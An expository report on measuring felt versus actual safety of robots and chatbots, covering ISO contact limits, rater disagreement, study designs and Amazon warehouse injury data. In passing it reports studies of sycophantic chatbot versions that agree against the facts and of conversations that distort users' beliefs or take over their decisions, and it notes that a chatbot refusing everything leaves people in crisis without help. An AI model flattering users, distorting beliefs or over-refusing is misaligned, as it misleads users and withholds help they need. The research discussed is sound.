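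The current ISO standard for industrial robot installations is ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). It includes one method based on distance and another based on contact. In the distance method, the robot must stay far enough from a person to stop before they reach it. A mandatory annex explains how to calculate this distance from factors such as the person's speed and the system's reaction time.

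The contact method lets the robot touch people but limits the force and pressure. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the standard lists limits for 29 body regions. It has separate limits for clamping, where the body part is trapped, and for brief impacts, where it can recoil. The list is in an advisory annex, but the main text refers to it and requires companies that install robots to measure contact forces and pressures. The standard doesn't cover robots in homes or places open to the public. An evaluator of a home robot could borrow the limits, but meeting them would not show that the robot is safe for children or frail people.

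Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits to a study at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limits for impacts shorter than half a second are at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates more force when the contact is brief.

A force limit can be converted into a speed limit by treating the tissue as a spring. When the robot hits an arm, it slows down and the arm speeds up until they move together. At that moment the spring is at its most compressed and holds the kinetic energy lost in the collision. Setting this energy equal to the most the tissue can take gives the highest safe speed:

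v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The standard uses 2 kg for a forearm. With a 10 kg robot, an assumed impact limit of 300 newtons and an assumed stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, the highest safe speed is 1.16 m/s.

If the forearm is trapped against a table, the force limit falls to 150 newtons, and 1/m_H becomes zero because the arm cannot recoil. The highest safe speed is then 0.24 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that the ISO method lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but still assumes that they can recoil. Here it would allow 0.58 m/s, more than twice the safe speed.

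For a given pressure limit, halving the contact area halves a robot arm's permitted speed, so a test of the bare arm doesn't cover the same arm holding a screwdriver.

Researchers are still validating the limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) notes that most of the limits came from unverified data in older literature. The team tested 112 people at 28 places on the body with a hand-cranked press and a swinging pendulum, increasing the load until it felt slightly painful. Men and women had different thresholds in some regions. The team did not test the neck muscle, because doctors feared that an impact there could damage important nerves.

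The 2025 standard repeats the limits from 2016, as Zanella and colleagues note. Standards committees will consider newer impact tests in the next revision, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV). In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) consider the current limits too restrictive for efficient work. They clamped 40 young men at 29 places on the body and recorded when pain began and when it became unbearable. The results varied considerably from person to person.

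All of these limits depend on volunteers saying when something hurts, so even this measure of actual safety is based on reported feelings. It still differs from felt safety because the volunteers reported pain from a known force, whereas a worker who says a robot feels safe is judging what it might do.

### Harmful answers from chatbots

Chatbot evaluations usually estimate actual safety from the share of answers that expert judges consider harmful. But a harmful answer injures someone only if they act on it and the action hurts them. If 1% of answers are harmful, 5% of the people who get one act on it and 2% of those are injured, there will be 10 injuries per million answers. Most tests measure only the first of these percentages. A new version that gives half as many harmful answers but is twice as likely to persuade people to act on them could cause just as many injuries.

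Counting only harmful statements also favors systems that say nothing. Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot that is switched off meets every contact limit. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every question never gives bad advice, but its refusal can leave someone in a crisis without help they urgently need. An evaluator should therefore count harmful omissions as well.

Conversation is harder to evaluate than driving. A crash happens at a known time and place, but the harm from a conversation may come months later and have many other causes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), one psychiatrist gave the example of telling someone they are doing fine, which may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Outsiders also usually can't see how many people ask a chatbot about suicide, so they write their own test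 questions. The rate of harmful answers they find applies to those questions, which may be much harder or easier than what people really ask.

The judges may also disagree. Jafari and colleagues wrote questions about mental health and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria without knowing which chatbot had written it.

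The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The correlation across all criteria was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from other error. Active listening had the highest correlation (0.295). The severity of potential harm (0.186) and its likelihood (0.161) had among the lowest.

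Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot made its limitations clear (0.087). One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 because they contained no explicit reminder that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, and considered it enough for an answer to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither of them holds. If a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure, the chatbots failed at least 92% of the time according to the first and never according to the second.

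The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations, where ratings were on average 0.602 points from their mean. They disagreed almost as much about answers that might support suicidal thoughts (0.598) and least about answers on ADHD (0.461). The paper emphasises suicide and self-harm, but the difference between topics is small on a five-point scale.

The psychiatrists may also have disagreed less about harm than the low correlation suggests. One psychiatrist's average ratings for severity and likelihood were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5. When nearly every answer gets a similar rating, the correlation can be low even if judges seldom differ by much. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high score meant more harm or less. The evidence of disagreement about the chatbot's limitations is more convincing, because the scores were far apart and the psychiatrists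 explained why.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their whole profession. Each rated every answer only once, so the study couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. But Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that when the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, responses on safety, empathy and correctness were again almost evenly split. More judges would give a more precise average but wouldn't settle which standard is right. An evaluator can instead report the rate of harmful answers under each judge's standard, and check whether one chatbot does better than another under all of them.

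Measurements of actual safety are also estimates, so when they disagree with felt safety, either may be wrong. Suppose workers are afraid of a robot arm that passes every ISO contact test. They may be overestimating the danger, but they may also be more easily hurt than the volunteers in Mainz, or have noticed that the arm sometimes carries a sharp part that nobody tested. An evaluator who assumes the test is right will dismiss their fear as poor calibration and overlook any real hazard.

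## Study designs that can separate the two

A company can measure felt safety and actual safety well and still not know how they are related. Suppose pedestrians say its delivery robot feels safe, and the robot rarely passes too close to them. They may feel safe because the robot drives carefully or because it has a friendly voice. To find out, an evaluator has to change either the driving or the voice while keeping the other the same, which three common study designs don't do.

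In a satisfaction survey of one shipped version, every respondent has used the same product. An average rating of 4.5 out of 5 is equally consistent with a product that has few hazards and one whose hazards users can't see. Measuring the incident rate as well adds little, because researchers can't tell from one average rating and one incident rate whether the rating would fall if incidents became more frequent.

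In an A/B test, a company gives each user one of two versions at random, so a difference in ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions. But if ratings are the only outcome, the test can't show which version is safer. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with a robot that made mistakes, trust depended on how severe a failure was and how aware of it the robot appeared to be. If trust rose after a software update, the ratings would not show whether the robot's failures had become less severe or the robot had just become better at acknowledging them.

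Some evaluators instead correlate felt safety with incidents across the users of a single system. These users all face roughly the same hazard, so most of the variation in felt safety comes from differences between the users. In *Integrating Perceptions*, 61 participants either rode on an evacuation robot as casualties or stood near its route as bystanders. How safe they felt varied with their role, their mood and their trust in the robot's consistency, but a passenger's mood doesn't affect how safely the robot drives.

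Rare harm also keeps the correlation between harm and felt safety close to zero. If one user in 1,000 gets hurt, and injured users rate their safety two standard deviations below everyone else, the correlation is −2 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about −0.06. An evaluator might conclude that harm and felt safety are unrelated, even though being hurt greatly lowered the victims' ratings. Causation can also run both ways. An incident makes people feel less safe, but people who feel safe may use the system more and so have more incidents.

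### Varying the hazard and the safety cue independently

The strongest design is an experiment that varies both the hazard and a safety cue, with people randomly assigned to every combination of the two. In an invented example, a delivery robot has a long or a short braking distance, and it either speaks in a friendly voice or stays silent. Pedestrians rate how safe they felt from 1 to 7, and cameras count near passes, in which the robot comes within half a metre of someone while still moving.

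| Braking distance | Voice | Felt safety (1 to 7) | Near passes per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | No | 4.0 | 8 |
| Short | No | 4.2 | 2 |
| Long | Yes | 5.4 | 10 |
| Short | Yes | 5.6 | 3 |

To find the average effect of better braking, the evaluator subtracts the long-braking result from the short-braking result, once without the voice and once with it, and averages the two differences. The effect of the voice comes from the same calculation with the roles exchanged:

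braking, felt safety: [(4.2 − 4.0) + (5.6 − 5.4)] / 2 = +0.2

braking, near passes: [(2 − 8) + (3 − 10)] / 2 = −6.5

voice, felt safety: [(5.4 − 4.0) + (5.6 − 4.2)] / 2 = +1.4

voice, near passes: [(10 − 8) + (3 − 2)] / 2 = +1.5

Pedestrians barely notice the robot's brakes, which protect them, but they do notice its voice, which makes encounters slightly more dangerous. If the voice doesn't change how the robot moves, the extra near passes must result from how pedestrians behave. They may walk closer to a robot that sounds friendly.

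Testing only two of the four robots could mislead the company. Suppose it compared its old robot (long braking, silent) with a new one (short braking, voice). Felt safety would rise by 1.6 points and near passes would fall by five. The voice accounts for 1.4 of the 1.6 points, but the company could credit the better brakes. If it instead compared the long-braking robot with a voice to the silent short-braking robot, the long-braking robot would score 1.2 points higher on felt safety despite having five times as many near passes.

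Averages can hide an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here the voice adds two near passes per 100 encounters when braking is poor and one when it is good. The absolute increase is larger with poor braking, but the percentage increase is larger with good braking (50% instead of 25%). An evaluator should therefore report the results for all four combinations of voice and braking along with the averages.

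The evaluator also needs to check that each factor changed what it was meant to change and nothing else. For example, if the robot slows down while it talks, the voice is no longer only a safety cue. A change meant to reduce the hazard may also fail. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different versions of a 20-minute conversation with the chatbot model GPT-4o. The model had safety-oriented instructions in some versions and minimal ones in others. The safety-oriented instructions had no measurable effect on how often the model gave harmful advice, although only 22 participants' conversations contained any, too few to rule out a large effect. Comparing how safe these groups felt would therefore have shown little about how people respond to a more dangerous chatbot.

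Few studies of interactive AI vary both factors, but *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) independently varied whether advice was flattering or candid and whether its style was human-like or machine-like. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) proposes a similar design for cars that converse with their drivers, varying the quality of the car's advice separately from the quality of its driving. This would show whether drivers who get good route suggestions from a car come to rely too much on its steering.

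### Randomised trials and blinded review

When an evaluator can't adjust the hazard directly, they can randomly assign people to use a system or an alternative, and have someone other than the user score the outcome. For example, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) had raters judge the security of participants' code and asked participants to judge it separately. Outside scoring matters because users can misjudge even what they have just seen, like the 42% who thought a robot had succeeded when it threw away the wrong object. This kind of trial shows whether using the system changes the outcome, but not which of its features is responsible.

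Finding no difference in such a trial can mean little. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a chatbot, all using the same model with different instructions. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was gently supportive, and one agreed with users even when the facts contradicted them. In one experiment, 198 people each wrote emails, got feedback from one version and revised their drafts. A separate language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback.

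Final emails written with the accuracy-first version scored 0.03 points higher for quality than those written with the uninstructed one, which was not a significant difference (95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18). Revising improved the emails by 0.30 points on average, so the true difference between versions could be more than half that size. The task may also have been too easy for better feedback to matter much.

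Blinding means that reviewers score outcomes without knowing which system produced them or how users rated it. This stops a reviewer's opinion of a company from affecting the scores, but blinding is harder when the material itself contains the cues that make users feel safe. A warm, confident chatbot answer can influence an expert reviewer as well as a user. To remove these cues, evaluators can mute videos of a robot or reduce a chatbot's answers to a list of recommendations. Reviewers can then judge the content, but they can't judge whether a confident tone makes people more likely to follow bad advice.

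Expert review also measures hazards, not injuries, and experts may not share a standard, as the psychiatrists' disagreement about chatbots' answers shows. If software does the reviewing and harm is rare, most of its warnings can be wrong even when it is accurate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 96% of harmful answers and 96% of safe ones. If 90 of every 100,000 answers are harmful, it will catch about 86 of them and wrongly flag about 4,000 safe ones, so only about 2% of its warnings will be correct. Luettgau and colleagues used a classifier that was 96% accurate on a test set, and they reviewed the flagged answers by hand before estimating that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful.

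### Linking ratings to logs

Companies that log sessions with their products can compare each log with the user's rating of that session. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) did this with more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model classified each conversation for the risk that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over their decisions. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these.

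The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, gave ratings well below average. Users probably gave low ratings when they realised something had gone wrong, and people with a new false belief usually don't realise this.

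These ratings measure approval, not felt safety, and users chose whether to give them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a safer answer. People who discuss their private lives with a chatbot may like it more than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet, although the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area. The classifications are also approximate. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so a classifier that labeled every moderate case severe would have passed this check.

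Ratings and logs should cover the same stretch of time. *Integrating Perceptions* fitted its safety formula only to ratings of the part of each trip in which the participant stayed in view of the robot's camera, because the formula needs the distance and speed that the camera recorded. A rating of the whole trip would have included moments that the formula didn't cover.

Researchers can also link records from the same people over a longer period. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot, followed participants for seven weeks. They logged their meals every day, chatted at least five times a week and completed a weekly mood questionnaire. Such data can show whether people feel better while their diet gets worse. But the participants received reminders and vouchers, so ordinary users might chat less and stop using the chatbot sooner.

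Asking for a rating can change the behaviour in the log. Feng describes a car that asks its driver to look ahead. The driver glances at the road and says "I'm ready", but the glance may show understanding or simple compliance. Asking passengers mid-ride how safe they feel may also make them more alert, so the evaluator should leave some randomly chosen passengers unasked and compare the two groups. An ineffective message can also look useful in the logs. If a car warns drivers mostly in easy situations, those who receive warnings will do better even if the warnings don't help.

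### Calibration tests

To test calibration, an evaluator asks people how likely an event is and compares their answers with how often it happens. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a chatbot's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Across two experiments with 301 participants, people tended to overestimate the chatbots' accuracy when they saw the usual explanations. The second experiment crossed three lengths of explanation with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

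The researchers chose questions that covered the chatbots' range of confidence fairly evenly, and the chatbots answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Unusually hard questions may therefore explain part of the overestimate, but they can't explain the effect of length, which is a safety cue in this setting.

The Brier score summarises how far people's probabilities are from what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

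N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability someone gave for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect predictions score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

The Brier score can make a serious misjudgment look small. The invented robot with long braking and a voice has near passes in 10 of 100 encounters. If pedestrians predict a 2% chance each time, their Brier score is 0.1 × 0.98² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0964. If they predict the correct 10%, it is 0.0900. The scores differ by only 0.0064, although the 2% prediction underestimates the chance of a near pass by a factor of five. An evaluator should therefore also report the average prediction next to the observed frequency, here 2% against 10%.

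People who can tell dangerous encounters from safe ones also get better (lower) Brier scores. Suppose all ten near passes in 100 encounters happen among the 20 on a crowded pavement. A pedestrian who predicts a 50% chance of a near pass for those 20 encounters and 0% for the other 80 scores 0.05, while one who always predicts 10% scores 0.09. Both are well calibrated, but only the first distinguishes the riskier encounters from the safer ones.

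Other studies measure calibration through people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. They saw the explanation last, so some of the added confidence may have come from more time to think.

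*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially affected calibration. This need not contradict the other results, because the researchers measured calibration by how steeply accuracy rose with confidence. If an explanation made everyone 20 percentage points more confident, that slope would stay the same.

Evaluators should ask people how safe they feel as well as how likely they think harm is, because a nervous flyer may know that a crash is extremely unlikely and still be terrified. Calibration tests, which compare people's estimates with actual rates, work best for fairly common events, such as near passes or wrong answers, because few people can distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

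### Ranking several systems

With several systems, an evaluator can rank them on felt safety and on actual safety and check whether the orders match. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [k(k² − 1)]

k is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. The four invented robots, in the order of the table above, rank fourth, third, second and first on felt safety and third, first, fourth and second on near passes. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 0. A ranking test would thus find no relationship, although better braking improves both measures, because the voice has a much larger effect on the felt-safety ranks.

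Naveed and Fain compared four versions of a chatbot on both accuracy and user ratings, though the ratings covered respect, satisfaction and trust rather than felt safety. They tested how often each version gave a true answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6%, the supportive version 44.7%, and the version told to agree 8.7%. In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one version. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the uninstructed version (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5).

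The reversal is only partial, because the uninstructed version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the two more agreeable versions. It also depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator uses to rank the versions, since all four scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary knowledge questions, where no user argued back. The accuracy-first version differed in tone as well as in agreement, so users may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that only an experiment that varies tone and agreement separately could determine which it was.

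A small set of systems gives weak evidence about whether felt and actual safety are related. Four systems can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly or be exactly reversed 8% of the time. With five systems, this falls to under 2%. An evaluator therefore needs at least five systems for even perfect agreement to be significant at the usual 5% level, and more if the agreement is only partial.

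### Delayed follow-up

A survey taken right after a conversation can miss harm that appears later or record harm that soon fades, so an evaluator may need to contact people again weeks or months later. Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being right after a chatbot conversation and again two to three weeks later. At first, people who had received personal advice felt worse than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the second survey.

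The main weakness of this design is that participants drop out. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of theirs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI about a year apart, kept 439 of 1,182, or 37.1%. The study used a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and adjusts the results, but this depends on assumptions about the people who are missing.

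Simple limits show how much the people who don't return could change the estimated rate of harm. Suppose 10% of those who return report some harm. If 95% return, the true rate is between 9.5% (if no missing person was harmed) and 14.5% (if every one was). If 37.1% return, it is between 3.7% and 66.6%. Recruiting more people at the start would make the estimate more precise but would not narrow these limits.

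### Exposing people to hazards

Any experiment that varies a hazard puts some people in the more dangerous condition. Researchers can limit the harm by comparing the existing product with an improved version, so that nobody faces more danger than they would have without the study. Pedestrians raise a further difficulty because, unlike the robot's customers, they haven't agreed to take part. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) explains that the number of participants is also an ethical question. A study that is too large harms people unnecessarily, and one that is too small may expose them to risk without producing a useful answer.

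Researchers can sometimes measure how often a hazard occurs without exposing anyone to it. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, software checked every chatbot message before participants saw it and replaced those it judged harmful. From the intercepted messages, the researchers calculated that 0.96% of participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Because of the filter, the trial couldn't show how participants would have felt about harmful advice or whether they would have followed it.

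Simulation is a partial solution because it protects participants from physical harm. Feng suggests randomised experiments in driving simulators to test the content and timing of a car's messages, since a driver who reacts too late won't cause a real crash. Video studies are safer still. Participants in Violette and colleagues' experiment bet on a robot they were never near, and a person was secretly controlling its arm. But participants who know that nothing can hurt them may report no fear, as may have happened with the virtual warehouse robot, so their felt safety may not carry over to a real encounter.

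An evaluator can combine real and simulated tests. For the delivery robot, they could record how pedestrians walk around the short-braking version with and without the voice, then replay those paths in a simulator where the robot has a longer braking distance. The ratings and walking paths would come from real encounters, and only the near passes would be simulated. This assumes that people walk the same way around a robot that takes longer to stop, which the evaluator could check with a padded robot on a test track.

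Simulated users serve a similar purpose in chatbot studies. They can press a chatbot thousands of times to change its answers, as in Naveed and Fain's accuracy test, without any real person being misled. But they can't feel unsafe or take a wrong dose.

### How many people and sessions

Detecting a change in felt safety takes far fewer people than detecting a change in rare harm. Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For the average ratings of two equal groups, Hickey and colleagues give this formula for the number of people per group:

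n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and Δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect half a point on a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, n = 2 × 1.5² × 2.8² / 0.5², or about 140 people per group.

For incidents, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the corresponding formula for two proportions:

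n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions would require about 470,000 sessions per group. One group would have only about 47 incidents and the other about 24. Detecting a smaller fall, from 1 to 0.75, would require about 2.2 million sessions per group.

Because of this gap, a company can adopt a harmful feature after a test that seemed adequate. With the same standard deviation, 18 people per group are enough to detect the friendly voice's 1.4-point effect on felt safety, but detecting the rise in near passes from 8 to 10 per 100 encounters takes about 3,200 encounters per group. A pilot with 50 people per group would very probably detect the increase in felt safety and miss the added danger.

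A surrogate measure reduces the number of sessions needed if it predicts harm. The better brakes cut near passes from 8 to 2 per 100 encounters, a difference detectable with about 200 encounters per group. A two-factor experiment also needs fewer participants than two separate experiments, because each person contributes to the estimates for both factors. About 280 people, or 70 for each combination, are enough to detect a half-point effect of either factor. Detecting a half-point interaction takes four times as many.

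Repeated sessions by the same person provide less information than the same number of sessions by different people. If the evaluator assigns each person to one version, Naqvi and colleagues' adjustment for clustered data multiplies the required number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of sessions per person and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar one person's sessions are. With 50 sessions per person and an ICC of 0.01, the 470,000 sessions per group become about 700,000, which requires 14,000 people per group.

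### Which design answers which question

| Design | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey of one version | How do current users rate the product? | No comparison, and no measure of harm |
| A/B test scored only by ratings | Which version do users rate higher? | The preferred version may be more dangerous |
| Correlation across users of one system | Which users feel safer? | Users differ more than the hazard does |
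| Two-factor experiment | How much do the hazard and the safety cue each change felt safety and harm? | Covers only hazards that people can ethically face |
| Randomised trial with an externally scored outcome | Does using the system lead to better outcomes than the alternative? | Doesn't show which feature is responsible |
| Ratings linked to logs | Do people give lower ratings to sessions that exposed them to hazards? | Doesn't show how they would have rated a safer session |
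| Calibration test | Do people expect harm as often as it occurs? | Hard to use for very rare harm |
| Ranking of several systems | Are the systems that feel safest also the ones that harm people least? | Needs at least five systems and doesn't explain a mismatch |
| Delayed follow-up | What harm appears after use, and what fades? | The people who drop out may be the ones who were harmed |
| Blinded expert review | How hazardous are the system's actions or answers? | Experts may disagree, and a hazard is not an injury |
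| Simulation | How often would a hazard arise in situations too dangerous to stage? | Felt safety may differ from that in a real encounter |

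## Robots in warehouses, buildings and homes

Amazon received its millionth warehouse robot in June 2025, according to BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines*. Many of these robots carry shelves of goods to workers who would otherwise walk miles a day to fetch them. American warehouses keep injury records, so researchers can compare injuries at sites with and without robots.

### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

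Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, severe injuries, such as broken bones, make people miss work. People with non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strains, keep working, often on lighter duties.

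The data came from injury reports that employers send to OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023, *Pain Points*). The sample covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

The paper lists its method as difference-in-differences-in-differences. The simpler two-difference version compares how injuries change in two groups of warehouses over the same period, so any lasting difference between the groups cancels out. A third difference repeats the comparison across another division, such as busy and quiet months, to remove trends that affect one group more than the other. The method can still give misleading results if something else changed at the robotic sites at the same time, such as the kind of goods they handled.

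With these percentages, the total number of injuries rises if a traditional warehouse has more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by a coalition of labour unions, puts the 2020 rates across Amazon's American facilities at 2.6 lost-time and 3.3 light-duty injuries per 100 workers. If a traditional warehouse had those rates of severe and non-severe injuries, applying the study's percentages would give 1.6 severe and 5.8 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 5.9 to 7.4.

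Because severity is defined by missed work, whether an injury counts as severe depends partly on what the employer does afterward. If robotic sites have more light work available, a sprained wrist that would count as severe at a traditional site could count as non-severe at a robotic one. In the example above, this difference in classification could explain at most 1.0 of the 2.5 extra non-severe injuries, because severe injuries fell by only 1.0.

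The timing of the injuries suggests that the pace of work contributes to them. Sprains and strains rose during busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, and Burtch and colleagues attribute this to faster and less varied work. Tests of the robots alone would miss this hazard, because a robot can meet every ISO contact limit and still bring shelves so quickly that the person unloading them gets hurt.

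### What workers' posts can show

The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older warehouses. But they also said they had to pick items two to three times as fast, and that the work was so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out".

These posts are about tiredness, boredom and preference, so they are only indirect evidence of felt safety. A worker can find a job easy and still expect to get hurt doing it. Workers also chose whether to post, and people who left because of an injury may have stopped posting.

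Workers may have noticed the end of the long walks and heavy lifting but not the gradual strain on their wrists and backs. Gutelius and Pinto note that repetitive injuries often develop so slowly that workers may not connect them with the job. Or workers may have known about the strain and preferred it to walking ten miles a day on concrete. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator could ask workers at both kinds of site how likely they were to fall and how likely they were to develop wrist pain, then compare their answers with each site's records of those injuries.

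In Gutelius and Pinto's own survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 41% reported having been injured there at some point. Among those who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53% did. This fits the explanation based on pace, but an injury could also make someone more sensitive to pressure. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted people with a grievance. The 41% also covers each worker's whole time at Amazon, so it can't be compared with the company's own rate of 6.7 injuries per 100 workers in 2022.

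### Amazon's figures and its critics' figures

Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower recordable and lost-time injury rates than its other sites in 2022. The recordable rate counts any work injury that needs more than basic first aid, while the lost-time rate counts only injuries that keep someone off work. The company's announcement doesn't give the rates, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

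Amazon's critics, by contrast, found higher injury rates at its robotic sites in earlier years. The union coalition calculated 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at these sites in 2019, over 54% more than at Amazon's other sites, according to the law student Nicholas Anway. The investigative outlet Reveal examined internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon disputed the label "serious" and said the recovery time it grants inflated the numbers.

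Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The coalition counts an injury as serious if it leads to time off or restricted duties. Burtch and colleagues found that injuries leading to time off were rarer at robotic sites, while those leading to restricted duties were more common. Robotic sites can therefore have both a lower lost-time rate and a higher rate of serious injuries as the coalition defines them.

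Amazon's claim about recordable injuries is harder to reconcile with the critics' figures, because recordable injuries include those that lead to light duty. Robotic sites may have improved between 2019 and 2022. Both sides also compared sites that may differ in size, staffing and products as well as in their use of robots.

The definition matters just as much for trends. In the Strategic Organizing Center's figures for all of Amazon's American facilities, lost-time injuries fell by more than half, from 2.6 per 100 workers in 2020 to 1.2 in 2024, but light-duty injuries rose from 3.3 to 4.5, so the combined rate fell only from 5.9 to 5.7.

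The reported improvement also depends on the starting year. The coalition's total for all recordable injuries fell by 9% from 2020 to 2024, but by 24% from 2021 to 2024. Amazon, starting from 2019, reports a 28% improvement in its US recordable injury rate and a 75% improvement in its lost-time injury rate. Evaluators should therefore show every year and report lost-time and light-duty injuries separately.

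The two sides also disagree about how Amazon compares with other companies. The coalition calculates that injury rates at the 456 sites Amazon classes as general warehouses were 66% higher in 2024 than at other companies' warehouses. Amazon objected to a similar earlier comparison because it left out large companies that do similar work but report under different industry codes. The coalition replied that it had used the code Amazon chose, as Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure* (2023) reports. Comparing Amazon with other companies doesn't settle whether robots cause injuries, because the companies differ in many ways.

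OSHA and Washington State's regulator cited Amazon for exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. According to Amazon, OSHA later withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations in a settlement, and a judge dismissed Washington's similar claims. These outcomes affect Amazon's legal liability but don't change the injury counts.

### Following a robot that makes mistakes

Researchers have staged situations in which following a robot looks unwise, because injury records can't show whether people rely on robots too much. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, by Robinette and colleagues (2016), describes the best-known experiment. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and the researchers later set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions to an exit, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

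This is evidence that, in an emergency, people may ignore a robot's recent mistakes. But the participants knew they were in a university study, and some may have trusted the researchers not to let a robot lead them into danger more than they trusted the robot itself.

People may also obey a robot they say they don't trust. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) describes an experiment in which people met either a faulty or a fault-free robot in a house. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, yet more than half of the participants followed the robot's odd requests, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. An evaluator who had only the trust ratings might have expected most people to refuse.

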